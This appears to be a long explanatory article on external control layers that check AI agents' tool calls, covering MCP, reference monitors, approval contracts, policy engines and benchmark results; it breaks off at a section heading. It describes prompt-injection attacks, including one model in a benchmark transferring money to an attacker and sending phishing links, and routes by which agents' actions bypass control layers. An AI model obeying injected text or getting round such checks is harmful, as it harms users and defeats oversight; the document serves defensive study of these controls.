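# Can external control boundaries for AI agents be relied on when tools and providers are black boxes?

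## Control boundaries, black boxes and end-to-end verification

An external control boundary is software that sits between an AI agent and the outside world and checks each action the agent proposes before it is carried out. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools over several steps. It can query a database, edit a file, send a message or pay an invoice, then read the result and decide what to do next. Engineers call the checking software a gate, a gateway, a host or a mediator. Here, "control layer" refers to all of them.

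Operating system designers worked out the basic idea of a control boundary in the early 1970s. A difficulty specific to agents is that the owner of the boundary often cannot see inside the systems on either side of it. One company runs the model and others run the tools. Each is a black box to the customer, who knows only its inputs, outputs and published description. Approving an action is useful only if the action that follows is the one approved. End-to-end verification means establishing, from the request through to the change in the world, that the intended effect and no other took place.

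### How an agent acts

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop of planning, acting with the available tools and observing the outcome. The model plans, but its output changes nothing by itself. Separate software, the runtime (which the paper calls the harness), turns that output into actions and the outcomes back into input. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) divides the work the same way, with the model proposing an action and the runtime setting the conditions under which the proposal takes effect.

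OpenAI's *Function calling* guide breaks one turn of the tool-calling loop into steps. The application sends the model a request and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its arguments. The application runs the code, sends the output back, and receives either a final answer or another call. A control layer belongs after the model returns a tool call and before the application runs any code.

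Some tools close that gap. Anthropic distinguishes client tools, which run in the customer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's systems. The customer enables a server tool in the request, and Anthropic has usually finished running it before the customer's application sees any record of the call.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for how agents find and call other people's tools. Its main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month at its July 2026 release, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Under Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a host application coordinates the model and enforces security policy and consent. The host contains a separate client for each server it connects to, and the servers provide the tools. A server may be a program on the same machine or a remote service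 that somebody else runs.

In an example from Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client requests a server's list of tools and receives the name "get_weather", a plain-language description and a schema that formally specifies the arguments the tool accepts. The model picks the tool. The client sends its name with the argument "New York", and the server replies that it is 72°F and partly cloudy, with a flag indicating that no error occurred. The reply doesn't show where the temperature came from or what else the server did while fetching it.

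Servers can also attach annotations to a tool, which hint that it only reads, may destroy something, can safely be called again, or reaches outside parties. The specification tells clients not to trust these hints unless they trust the server. Model Context Protocol (2026), a March post by the protocol's maintainers, explains that a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files. It recommends network controls or sandboxing (running software in a confined environment) for anyone who needs a guarantee. The previous edition of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), states that MCP cannot enforce its security principles at the protocol level.

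The same March post explains prompt injection, the attack that makes an outside check most attractive. An attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a calendar entry. Language models follow instructions in what they read and can't reliably tell the user's instructions from the attacker's. Researchers demonstrated the attack with a malicious Google Calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The programmer Simon Willison calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward.

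An outside layer can limit the harm from prompt injection without making the model harder to fool. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor that allows or denies each request an agent makes and each untrusted item it reads. One version removes chosen tools as soon as the agent reads something untrusted. The attacker's instructions may still reach the model, but the agent no longer has the tools needed to carry them out.

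### The reference monitor and complete mediation

The standard for judging such a layer comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and write their own programs on it. Anderson worried about a malicious user who already has legitimate access and looks for a flaw that gives them control of the operating system. Operating systems at the time had more than 100,000 instructions, nearly all with unrestricted access to memory, so a flaw almost anywhere could give the user that control.

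Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. It checks every reference that a running program makes to data, to other programs or to devices, and compares it with what the program's user may do, down to whether the user may write or only read. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three conditions:

- It must be tamper-proof, because nobody can vouch for a check that an attacker can alter.
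- It must always run, for every program, the operating system included.
- It must be small enough for analysis and testing to show that it is correct.

*Ring-0 by Default* (2026) audits agent defences against these conditions and concludes that only defences outside the model can be tamper-proof and impossible to bypass. Being outside the model is not enough, though. MCP puts enforcement in the host, the application that also coordinates the model, so if the agent can run code with the host's privileges, the enforcement may not be tamper-proof.

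Complete mediation is the "always" condition stated as a design principle. It goes back to a 1975 article by Saltzer and Schroeder, and *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies it to agents, requiring each access to whatever a system protects to pass through the authorization that governs it. For an agent, this means that every external action must pass through the control layer. An external action is one that reads protected data, discloses data, or changes something outside the agent. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* adds that the agent must have no other way to act, which takes isolation as well as a checkpoint. It counts as "the agent" the model, the code that drives it, and any process that either of them starts, including a script that the agent wrote and launched. In the command-line agents that *Ring-0 by Default* examined, mediation was incomplete because the file tool could refuse to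 write a file and the agent could then write it through the shell, the program that runs typed commands.

Current designs put the check at different depths. *AgentBouncer* (2026) works at the level of system calls, the requests a program makes to the core of the operating system, and evaluates each before the core executes it, so that a denied operation never takes effect. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) works at the level of tool calls and writes the cycle out formally. Let *s* be the current state of the agent's environment, so far as the policy cares about it, and *t* the proposed call. The monitor suspends the call and computes the state it would lead to:

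*s′* = Δ(*s*, *t*)

Δ maps the current state *s* and a call to the next state *s′*. If the policy rejects *s′*, the monitor blocks the call, keeps *s* and returns feedback to the agent. If the policy accepts *s′*, the tool runs and *s′* becomes the current state.

In the second case, the monitor has recorded the state it predicted. That prediction may well match the result if the monitor's owner can read the tool's code. When the tool is a black box, Δ is a guess based on the tool's description, and the monitor's record can gradually diverge from the actual state even if no one breaks a rule.

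Anderson did not face this problem in the same form, because his monitor guarded memory, files and devices on a machine that also carried out the reference. Steinder and Franke (2026) point to this difference in *Towards an Agent Operating System*. Classical operating systems assume that programs act on resources the platform controls, whereas agents send emails, execute financial transactions and delete production records, often irreversibly. For a related reason, *Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes a monitor that rules on a single, exactly specified action, rather than on whether a subject may access an object, as conventional monitors often do. It ties the permission it issues to evidence collected after execution. A separate literature covers where that evidence can come from.

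### The end-to-end argument

In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark considered how to divide functions between a communication network and the programs that use it. They argued that the network alone cannot completely provide functions that need the knowledge and help of the application at the end points, although a partial version inside the network may improve performance.

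The paper's main example is a file transfer in which computer A must get a file onto computer B's disk undamaged. A program at A reads the file from disk, the network carries it in packets, and a program at B writes it to B's disk. A disk may misread the data, software at either end may copy it incorrectly, a processor may make a passing error, the network may lose or duplicate a packet, and either machine may crash partway through. A perfect network would prevent only the network errors. The solution is to store a checksum, a short value computed from the file's contents, with the file. After writing the file, B reads it back from disk, recomputes the checksum and sends the result to A. If the values match, A declares the transfer successful; otherwise it starts again. This check catches errors from all of these sources, including the network, so a better network only saves some retries.

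"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a real case at M.I.T., where a network checked every packet on each hop between gateways, so programmers assumed transmission was reliable. The checks didn't cover data being copied inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes there about once every million bytes. This corrupted source files of an operating system, which their owners had to repair by hand from old printed listings.

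A control layer sits roughly where that gateway sat. It can verify that a request was well formed, that someone had authorized it, and that it was sent. For a purchase order, it cannot verify that the supplier recorded the right quantity. Saltzer and colleagues make the same distinction using delivery receipts. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, told a sender when a message had reached the target machine. Applications found little use for this, because they needed confirmation that the target had acted, which only the target application could provide.

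A control layer between an agent and its tools is still useful for stopping bad requests, even though confirming good results has to happen elsewhere. Saltzer and colleagues allow that a network might encrypt all traffic automatically, to keep a misbehaving user or program from deliberately sending out information it should not. The end point cannot be trusted with that job because it may be the source of the leak. An agent open to prompt injection cannot be trusted to block its own bad requests for the same reason.

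Verification is also harder for agents than in the file transfer, where both halves of the checking program belong to one application and B's half can read B's disk. When the far end is somebody else's service, the report that a task was done comes from the same service whose work is being checked. It isn't always obvious where the far end is, either. Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline rather than an absolute rule, and they warn designers to identify the end points carefully.

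### Two black boxes

The customer deals with a tool provider, which runs a service the agent calls, and a model provider, which runs the language model and returns its output. The customer's requests to the model provider may pass through a relay, a third party that can read and alter them.

| | What the customer sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Tool provider | The tool's name, description, schema and annotations; the reply or the error | The code behind the tool; side effects; data the service keeps; whether the reply matches what happened |
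| Model provider | The advertised model; the text and tool calls it returns; a record of any server tools | Which model produced the output; changes made since last week; how its server tools work |
| Relay | The service it advertises; replies that look like the model provider's | Whether it altered the request or the reply; which model it really used; what it copied |

An example in the MCP specification shows how much a tool provider can withhold without being dishonest. A server creates a shopping basket and returns an identifier, "bsk_a1b2c3". The server keeps the contents, and later calls use the identifier to add items. A control layer that approves such a call has the identifier of the basket being changed, but not the basket's contents.

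With model providers, the problem is more often identity and quality. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, points out that an agent delegating work to another agent sees only the advertisement and the responses. A provider can silently swap the model without changing the advertisement. Mittal imagines an agent that asks another to summarize a contract's indemnification clauses. The second agent runs on a smaller, cheaper model and returns clean legal prose that is wrong, with no error message or timeout. Such errors also compound. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent, the final answer is right about 61% of the time (0.85³).

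Shi and DiFranzo audited 63 public documents about agent systems, which they chose for their detail; 46 were research papers. They could clearly see how the system mediated tool use in 40 documents, but found clear evidence of independent validation of results in only 4 and of recovery from a wrong action in 2. The systems may have undisclosed controls, so these figures measure only what an outsider can learn from the documents.

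For a control layer, the position of each black box matters more than how opaque it is. The model comes before the check, so if a provider substitutes a worse model or a relay rewrites its output, the result is a bad proposal that the layer can still refuse. The tool comes after the check, so any misbehaviour happens after the layer has approved the call. The check doesn't cover everything on the model side, though. A server tool acts before the call reaches the customer's layer, and every request to the model discloses the conversation to the provider and any relay on the way.

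### Necessary or sufficient

The claim that an agent's safety depends on routing every external action through the control layer can mean that complete mediation is necessary for safety (if any action can bypass the layer, the system is unsafe) or that it is sufficient (if every action goes through the layer, the system is safe). Neither claim implies the other. An agent with an unchecked connection to a weather service might never hurt anyone, although even there the city name field could be used to leak a password. Complete mediation also doesn't prevent harm if the layer approves a call to a tool that is described as reading files but actually deletes them. Even when every tool works as described, actions that are each permissible can combine to cause harm.

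Anderson never claimed that the checking mechanism was enough to make a system secure. He wrote that it is "not a model of secure computing". It confines running programs, and a secure system also needs authorization, access control and proper labelling around it. He was much firmer that the mechanism is necessary, since one of his three conditions is that the check always runs. But he was writing about computers whose operating system controlled every resource worth protecting.

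## How a control layer checks and sends a single action

Products that ask for approval before an agent acts differ in what the approval covers. *HGC* (Majid, 2026) compares their public documentation. DeepSeek Harness grants permission for one tool call, whereas OpenAI's Codex can approve a category of commands for a whole session. Amazon's AgentCore gateway applies a policy with no person involved, and in one mode it logs its decisions without blocking anything. If a company replaced one agent with another, a manager's approval of one order could become permission to place orders for the whole session.

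Majid proposes a common standard, the Host Governance Contract, which specifies what a control layer must do with each action, whichever runtime proposes it. The control layer, called the host, must decide which actions may go ahead and keep the authoritative record. The contract applies to external actions in the sense used here. Under the contract, these include sending a confidential document to a model provider, even if the agent calls no tool.

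### One purchase order, from proposal to record

In Majid's main example, a purchasing officer starts a run, a defined piece of work with a fixed scope of authority. The host keeps linked records of the runtime it has accepted, the run, each version of each proposed action, each decision, and each execution.

The runtime proposes an order with a supplier, an amount and a delivery address. The proposal carries no permission, and neither does the runtime's ability to call the ordering tool. The host first fixes exactly what it would send: the operation, the target system, the identity it will act under, the inputs, and any conditions that must hold beforehand. If the order links to an attachment that someone could edit, the host must either pin down its content or check it again before sending. The host then gives the proposal an action key:

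*k* = (*r*, *a*, *v*)

Here *r* is the run, *a* is the action within it, and *v* is the revision. If the order is the third action of run 12, its first version has the key (12, 3, 1). The host rejects any attempt to reuse a key with different content.

Next the host checks standing authority, meaning whether the officer may place orders of this kind. It separately checks whether a manager has approved this order, as company policy requires. A manager's approval cannot give the officer authority the officer lacks. An automated reviewer cannot replace the manager where the policy requires a person, and silence does not count as approval. The host then decides whether to allow the order, deny it or wait.

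If the manager approves (12, 3, 1) and the runtime then changes the delivery address, the order becomes a new revision, (12, 3, 2). The supplier and the amount are the same, but the address is part of the content that the host fixed. The manager's decision applies only to the first revision, so the host needs a new decision before it can send the second. Without this rule, an attacker who hid instructions in a supplier's email could wait for the manager to approve a legitimate order and then divert the goods. This protection works only if the address is listed among the fields that matter to approval. That list is not in the contract itself but in a separate profile for each kind of operation.

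Once the decision is "allow", the host creates an admission, a lasting record that authorizes one attempt and contains a single right to send. Immediately before sending, the host checks the officer's authority and the manager's approval again, in case either has lapsed. It also checks that the process about to send the order is still in charge of it. The host then marks the right as used, in storage that survives a crash, and only then sends the order.

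That sequence prevents a restart from causing a duplicate purchase. Under Majid's sequence, the host marks the right as used before sending the order and never reopens a used right. If it crashes between the two steps, the order may not have been sent, so the company may have to find out what happened and authorize a new attempt. If the host sent the order first and recorded it afterwards, a crash in between would leave no record of the order, and the restarted host might send it again. The host must also disable automatic retries in the software that connects it to the supplier, since these could repeat the request without the host detecting it.

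Finally, the host records the outcome as succeeded, failed or unknown. A timeout counts as unknown because the supplier may have accepted the order before the connection dropped. The host then holds back conflicting orders until it has evidence of the outcome.

An approval can also become outdated while the content of the action stays the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invoice whose vendor the company blocks after someone has approved the payment. The invoice number and amount are the same, but there is no longer a reason to pay. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to both the action's content and the current state of the task. Each approval also has an expiry time and can be used only once. Blocking the vendor changes the task's state, which voids the approval. As in Majid's design, the software marks the approval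 as used before it does anything irreversible, and the approval stays used if the software then crashes.

Action keys cannot recognize every duplicate, because an agent can propose the same purchase again as a new action with a new key. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) tested controls on 4,036 such repeats. Ordinary single-use tokens stopped the agent from reusing an old token, but the system issued a fresh one for each equivalent request. The paper proposes CapLease, which ties every token to the user decision behind it, so asking again does not produce a second permission. In another comparison, over 282 workflows, checking authority alone stopped calls that nobody had ever authorized, but let through altered parameters, reissued approvals and duplicate executions. Tracking only whether a permission had been used showed the opposite pattern.

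Under Majid's contract, the host would hold back a repeat order with a new key while the first order's outcome was still unknown. Otherwise, the repeat order would need its own decision. A manager in a hurry might well approve the same purchase twice, and Majid concedes that a precise record of approvals cannot prevent careless ones.

### What the contract assumes

The contract's protection rests on three assumptions, which Majid describes as obligations on whoever deploys it:

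- Every effect that the deployment claims to control passes through the host, which withholds any password or network route that would let the runtime go round it.
- Nobody can silently alter or roll back the host's records, and simultaneous checks happen in a consistent order.
- Admissions and used rights are in lasting storage before a request can leave, so that a restart cannot revive a used right.

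Majid uses these assumptions and the host's obligations to argue for three properties: a proposal does not create authority, an approval does not cover changed content, and recovery from a crash does not restore a used right. Majid's argument for the second is that the host refuses a key that comes back with different content, requires a new decision for any material change, and sends only the revision to which the decision applies. The changed purchase order therefore has no approval, as long as the host checks the content it actually sends.

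These are proof sketches, and no computer has checked them. The contract is a design that has not been implemented or measured. Majid proposes 13 tests for future implementations, including one that crashes the host before it uses the right, between using it and sending, and after sending. He says the contract limits the host to at most one send for each key but doesn't guarantee exactly one effect at the supplier, because the supplier's system might process a single request twice.

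*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a small working example of a similar design for money transfers. It issues a permission for one exact action, which the agent's side can redeem once. In each of 100 trials, exactly one of 32 simultaneous attempts to redeem the same permission succeeded. The trials support the claim about simultaneous attempts but not the one about surviving a crash, because the example keeps its permissions in memory. The paper also lists what its specification cannot establish, including whether the recorded intent matches what the person wanted and whether the outside system carries out the action faithfully.

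### Testing eight invariants

More evidence is available on the checks themselves. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, defined eight invariants, conditions that must hold however the model behaves, and tested them in systems that use MCP or something like it:

- A tool's description never grants authority.
- An approval counts only if a matching grant already exists.
- Trusted code works out which resource a call will touch, whatever the caller suggests.
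- Permissions belong to identified callers, including people acting by delegation.
- A grant covers particular operations and resources, and it can expire or be withdrawn.
- When data moves between tools through an explicit transfer, the layer checks both the source and the destination.
- Each refusal leaves a log entry for that attempt.
- Protocol details are explicit, and a one-time approval works once, for the caller and request it belongs to.

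At the centre is the grant predicate, the condition that a call must satisfy before anything else matters. For a caller *p*, an operation *c*, a resource *r* and a time *t*, the layer looks for a grant *g* such that

active(*g*, *t*) ∧ caller(*g*) = *p* ∧ operation(*g*) = *c* ∧ resource(*g*) = *r*

The grant's scopes, which are named categories of permission, must also match. If no grant meets every condition, the layer refuses the call. In Liu's example, a user has permission to read a calendar note. Text from outside instructs the system to forward a secret to an attacker, and the user clicks "yes" on the confirmation prompt. The layer still refuses, because the grant to read the calendar doesn't cover sending anything to the attacker's address. The predicate doesn't check who owns the resource, because a check on ownership alone would wrongly block a colleague who has a delegated grant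 to read someone else's note.

Liu implemented the invariants twice. One version, HCP, is a single runtime that holds the grants, tasks and data. The other is a gateway in front of a service with an access-control list, and it shares none of HCP's policy or runtime code. A script attempted 18 violations and 25 legitimate workflows under each version and under three weaker configurations. Because the script always attempts the forbidden action, the results measure the checks rather than how easily a model can be tricked into attempting it.

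| Configuration | Violations that succeeded (of 18) | Legitimate workflows completed (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Connection only | 18 | 25 |
| Connection-level checks, operator accepts prompts | 11 | 24 |
| The same checks, operator declines risky prompts | 3 | 14 |
| HCP | 0 | 25 |
| Gateway with access-control list | 0 | 25 |

Declining every risky prompt stopped most violations but also stopped 11 legitimate workflows. The grant-based versions avoided that trade-off here because they had accurate grants to consult.

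Liu also removed 16 checks from HCP, one at a time. Without the grant check, six of the violations succeeded. Seven of the removals let no new violation through, sometimes because a later check blocked the action. Separate tests showed that most of those seven checks still mattered. In one of these tests, the system relied on a caller's false hint about which resource it was requesting and permitted an unauthorized read.

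The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because Liu wrote the violations around the same properties that both versions enforce. They show that the invariants are consistent enough to build in two different ways without breaking ordinary work, but they don't measure how well the layer would handle attacks nobody had anticipated.

### The same checks with live models

For a less tailored test, Liu used 24 tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates email, banking, travel and messaging and plants attackers' instructions in the material an agent reads. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted the tasks. Without a controller, DeepSeek carried out four attacker goals: it transferred money to the attacker, posted a secret on a web page, removed a user from a workspace and sent a colleague a phishing link. With a controller, it carried out none. The gateway blocked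 all 7 calls that served an attacker's goal, and HCP blocked all 3.

The planted text reached the GPT model in 141 of 144 attacked sessions, and the model never tried to follow it. The evidence for blocking live attacks therefore consists of ten calls by one model, and the difference from direct runs is not statistically significant. A follow-up with three more models and 24 new tasks added no evidence of blocking, because none of the models attempted the attacker's goal, even without a controller.

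The follow-up gives more information about how the controllers affect performance when there is no attack. On those tasks, the models succeeded in 68 of 69 sessions when they acted directly, 60 of 68 behind the gateway and 59 of 67 behind HCP. Both controllers took their grants from the benchmark's model answers, so they could refuse a call if the agent chose a different meeting time or title from the answer key. Liu replayed 241 refused writes from the two studies and found that 219 differed in substance from the model answers, while only one was demonstrably equivalent. Loosening the matching of date formats, city names or capital letters would not have admitted any of them.

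Model answers show one acceptable way to do a task, and there may be others, so 219 users would not necessarily have objected. A company deploying such a layer would have a harder problem, because it has no answer key to base its grants on. With broader grants, the layer would refuse honest work less often but leave an attacker more room.

HCP and the gateway add little delay. Copying a file through a real MCP server took a median of 2.28 milliseconds without a controller. HCP added 0.26 and 0.31 milliseconds in two rounds of measurement, and the gateway added 0.10 and 0.03. The GPT model took 4.6 seconds to answer a typical request, so users would not notice either delay. But HCP keeps every task and log entry in memory, and its memory use grew by 7.7 megabytes over 1,000 workflows, compared with 0.7 for the gateway.

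All of these results assume that adapters, the code that connects the control layer to each tool, are honest. Liu trusts an adapter to declare which permissions the tool needs, what effects it has and what kinds of data it accepts, and to identify the resource that the tool will actually use. HCP runs its adapters inside its own process, where a malicious one could change the grants themselves. With another company's service, even an honest adapter can identify only the resource named in the request. If the service also accesses a second account, the grant predicate will have approved an accurate but incomplete description of the action. The checks also let a secret through if it is sent as ordinary text to a permitted destination.

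### Policy engines with proofs

A grant matches one call at a time, but many sensible rules depend on what happened earlier. An email to an outside address may be harmless unless the agent has just read both a stranger's document and a confidential file. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a monitor called FORGE for rules of this sort. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with a link wherever one event may have influenced another. Users write the policy in Datalog, a logic language designed for querying databases. One rule reads:

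`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

The rule denies action *a* if *a* sends something outside, was influenced by untrusted material, and carries sensitive data. Other rules pass the "tainted" and "secret" labels along the links, so both labels reach an email no matter how many steps separate it from the original files. If the policy yields both an allow and a deny, the deny takes precedence. If it yields neither, a default applies.

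FORGE guarantees that an action never executes if the policy derives a denial for it. Palumbo and colleagues make this guarantee conditional on complete mediation and on what they call faithful observation, which means that the facts given to the policy correctly describe the events, the identities and the links between them. The guarantee does not cover whether the policy itself is correct. FORGE can use a language model to translate written instructions into Datalog, but nothing proves that the translation is right.

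On AgentDojo, with the older GPT-4o as the agent and the user's request repeated after each batch of tool results, attacks succeeded in 14.1% of runs. Adding FORGE with a policy that traces where each action's arguments came from reduced this to 0.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter policy, which blocks any consequential call once untrusted material has entered the agent's context, reduced attacks to 0.6% but completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks. The same engine enforced both policies, so the difference in task completion comes from the choice of policy. In a separate customer-service test, the engine's median decision time was below one millisecond.

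In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) treat permission as something an agent uses up. In their example, an agent must send the public part of a private report to Alice, once. Agenra checks the proposed email against two lists, one of what the user permits and one of what the application permits, and both must have a send remaining. The permitted address comes from a designated directory lookup, so an address in another document cannot replace it. Agenra deducts the send from both lists before the mail tool runs and does not restore it if the tool fails. If the task requires a reviewer's approval, that approval covers only the exact call and works once. An agent that recomputes the summary needs a new approval, even if the wording is identical.

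Counting permissions this way means that widening one can block a task that was previously allowed. Suppose the first permission on a list allows one deletion of file B and the second allows one deletion of file A. An agent can delete A and then B. Now someone widens the first permission to cover either file. Agenra uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A uses up the widened one, and the remaining permission doesn't cover B. The agent could instead delete A twice, which the original list did not allow. Agenra includes a check on policy changes because of these effects.

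Agenra's proofs are stronger in form than FORGE's argument. Agenra's core is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof, and the functions proved correct are the ones that run. One theorem states that every protected call that goes out has passed the other checks and consumed an unused approval for exactly that operation and those arguments. The theorem holds only if no call bypasses the monitor and the system handles one call at a time. The proofs do not cover the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the core, the labels that mark data as public or confidential, or the behaviour of the tools.

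The proofs also can't supply a rule that the policy's author forgot. In trials with live agents, Agenra ran with an early policy that restricted the email to public text but didn't require the text to come from the report. Shivakumar and colleagues later replayed the recorded calls and found five that this policy would have wrongly allowed. In a separate test, the registration for a tool that deletes files in batches listed fewer effects than the tool had. The monitor approved the call, and the tool carried out an undeclared deletion.

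## Whether every external action passes through the control layer

The guarantees of Agenra, FORGE and Majid's contract all depend on complete mediation, meaning that every external action passes through the control layer. Liu's eight invariants describe only what a layer does with the calls it receives. A control layer cannot verify complete mediation from its own records, because an action that bypasses it leaves no entry there.

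Complete mediation depends on the deployment, specifically on which credentials the agent's processes can read, which addresses they can reach, and what other software acts on their output. Two companies can install the same control layer, but only one might have complete mediation. That company can lose it if a developer adds a tool whose actions bypass the layer.

### Routes around the layer

Wang (2026), in *ZeroGate*, lists several routes that an enforcing layer has to cover: retries, alternative credentials, direct calls through a service's software kit, shell subprocesses and background workers. With open network access and unchecked protocol messages added, the routes fall into six kinds:

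- Credentials the agent holds. If the agent can read an access key in a file or in its environment, it can call the service directly.
- Direct network access. An agent without any key can still send data to a server that accepts connections from anyone.
- General shell commands. A layer that checks tool calls receives one command, which may start other programs, change files and open connections.
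- Background workers. A thread or queued job may carry on after someone cancels the run, and a scheduled job may later execute a file that the agent wrote.
- Retries by connectors. These repeat a request without a new decision, so Majid's contract has the host disable them.
- Protocol messages that the policy does not cover. MCP servers offer prompts (prepared instructions) and resources (data to read) as well as tools. By Majid's reading of Amazon's documentation, the policy on the AgentCore gateway covers tool calls but not requests for prompts and resources. A resource request can read protected data, which makes it an external action.

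A deployment needs to control the network as well as check tool calls. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, argues that even perfect mediation of tool calls is useless if the agent can open its own connections. A network control also covers child processes, which may never make a tool call, but it usually identifies only where traffic is going. It can distinguish a read from a deletion, or one recipient from another, only if the protocol exposes this information or the control can decrypt the traffic at a trusted point.

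Silverlock also treats a remote MCP server as a separate boundary, with its own network access and connections to other services, which the customer's layer does not control.

### An approval pause that stops only one branch

Some actions escape the control layer because of how the agent's own software schedules its work. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested approval steps, cancellation and time limits in six open-source frameworks, which developers use to build runtimes. An operator might rely on any of these features to stop an agent.

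Khan sets out what operators expect of these controls as a "barrier contract" with four clauses:

- While a run is paused for approval, none of its controlled actions executes.
- A rejected action never executes.
- Each action executes at most once, even if the run stops and resumes.
- After the caller learns that a run was cancelled or timed out, none of its actions takes effect.

An action counts as executed once the tool can no longer take it back, for example after submitting an email for delivery. No framework formally guarantees this contract. Khan infers it from the names of the controls, the frameworks' documentation and advice written for developers. He leaves it to the maintainers to say whether a given gap is a bug or a design choice.

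None of the six frameworks kept the whole contract:

| Framework | Parallel action runs during an approval pause | Earlier action repeats on resuming | Action takes effect after cancellation | Action takes effect after the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
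| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | No approval step before actions | Not applicable or not tested | Yes | Yes, and the caller has to wait for it |

The most serious failure, shown in the first column of results, occurred in five of the six frameworks. An approval step paused its own branch of the work while an action in a parallel branch went ahead. Suppose an agent proposes a purchase order and, in the same step, an email confirming the order to the supplier. The email goes out while the order waits for a manager's approval. If the manager rejects the order, the supplier already has the confirmation.

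An action running in parallel with the approval step goes ahead without waiting for approval, which matters most to operators who add one approval step and expect the whole run to wait. CrewAI, the sixth framework, asks for human feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause for a parallel action to bypass.

Khan found these failures with very small workflows that involved no language model. He also generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them on LangGraph, which executes work in steps that can contain several branches. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps ran, nor did any of the 363 that followed the approval on its own branch. The pause stops the next step from starting but does not interrupt the current one. A faster decision by the manager would not stop the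 actions in the current step, because they finish before the framework returns control to anyone who could deliver a decision.

### How often live models trigger it

For the leak to happen, a model has to propose the consequential action alongside another call in the same turn. Khan gave four models three tasks that tend to produce this pattern and ran their proposals through LangGraph. The action executed during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs:

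| Model | Runs with a leak (of 300) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 0 |

The action leaked every time a model proposed the pattern, so the differences between models come entirely from how often they propose actions in parallel. GPT-4o also triggered the leak in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js, so the problem is not confined to one scheduler or programming language.

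Khan chose the tasks for their tendency to cause the leak, so the figure of 215 in 1,200 is not a rate for everyday use. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks that he did not write, two models mostly gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. None of the 71 batches of calls that included a consequential action also included a harmless lookup, although GPT-4o put two consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 batches.

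Whether a model proposes actions in parallel seems to depend heavily on the task. When Khan gave GPT-4o five kinds of job that each needed two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team, it proposed both at once in all 500 runs. Such jobs are not rare, since 45 of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and 15 of its 50 airline tasks need at least two consequential actions. The models tested are well behind current ones, and a newer model might propose parallel actions more or less often. An operator who relies on a model proposing one action at a time could lose that protection when the model is next updated.

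Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures from three projects' issue trackers. The failures include repeated actions and work that continued after it was cancelled, but no user reported an action executing while they were deciding whether to approve another. Users may not notice when this happens, so the absence of reports is weak evidence about whether it does.

### An external gate and its condition

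Khan argues that a framework that runs branches in parallel has three options. It can make every consequential action wait for all the approvals in its step, which gives up some parallelism. It can accept the leak, or it can hold each action at a checkpoint that the step's schedule does not control. A framework could build the checkpoint in, but Khan puts it in a separate program, SoundGate, so that the same checkpoint works with many frameworks.

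A short piece of code around each tool, the wrapper, asks SoundGate for permission before the tool acts. It identifies the action by a pair (*r*, *k*), where *r* is the run and *k* is a key that stays the same if the framework repeats the action. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled run *r*, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released (*r*, *k*), refuse it as a duplicate.
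3. If someone has rejected (*r*, *k*), refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it.

In the purchase-order example, the email would wait at the gate if the company had marked it as needing approval. Other branches could continue to read data while it waited. When Khan routed the actions from the same 1,200 live runs through SoundGate, none executed during the pause. The gate also did not block legitimate work in a small test of 20 τ-bench tasks, where it approved every request immediately. It released all 20 consequential actions and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each.

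With the repair, the four clauses hold if every operation with an outside effect waits for the gate to release its pair (*r*, *k*). Khan proved the gate's decision rules in a mathematical model, then ran the model and the real program side by side through 12 million random operations without finding a difference. The proof and the test cover what the gate does with requests, but they don't show that every tool makes a request, a condition Khan calls the complete-mediation contract.

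The wrapper takes 22 lines of Python. Khan says the main work of integration is finding every tool in a large codebase that needs it. His scanning program flags tools that the code calls directly, but it misses calls assembled at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries. If a developer forgets to wrap a tool, it runs unchecked and no error message appears.

### Taking the credentials away from the agent

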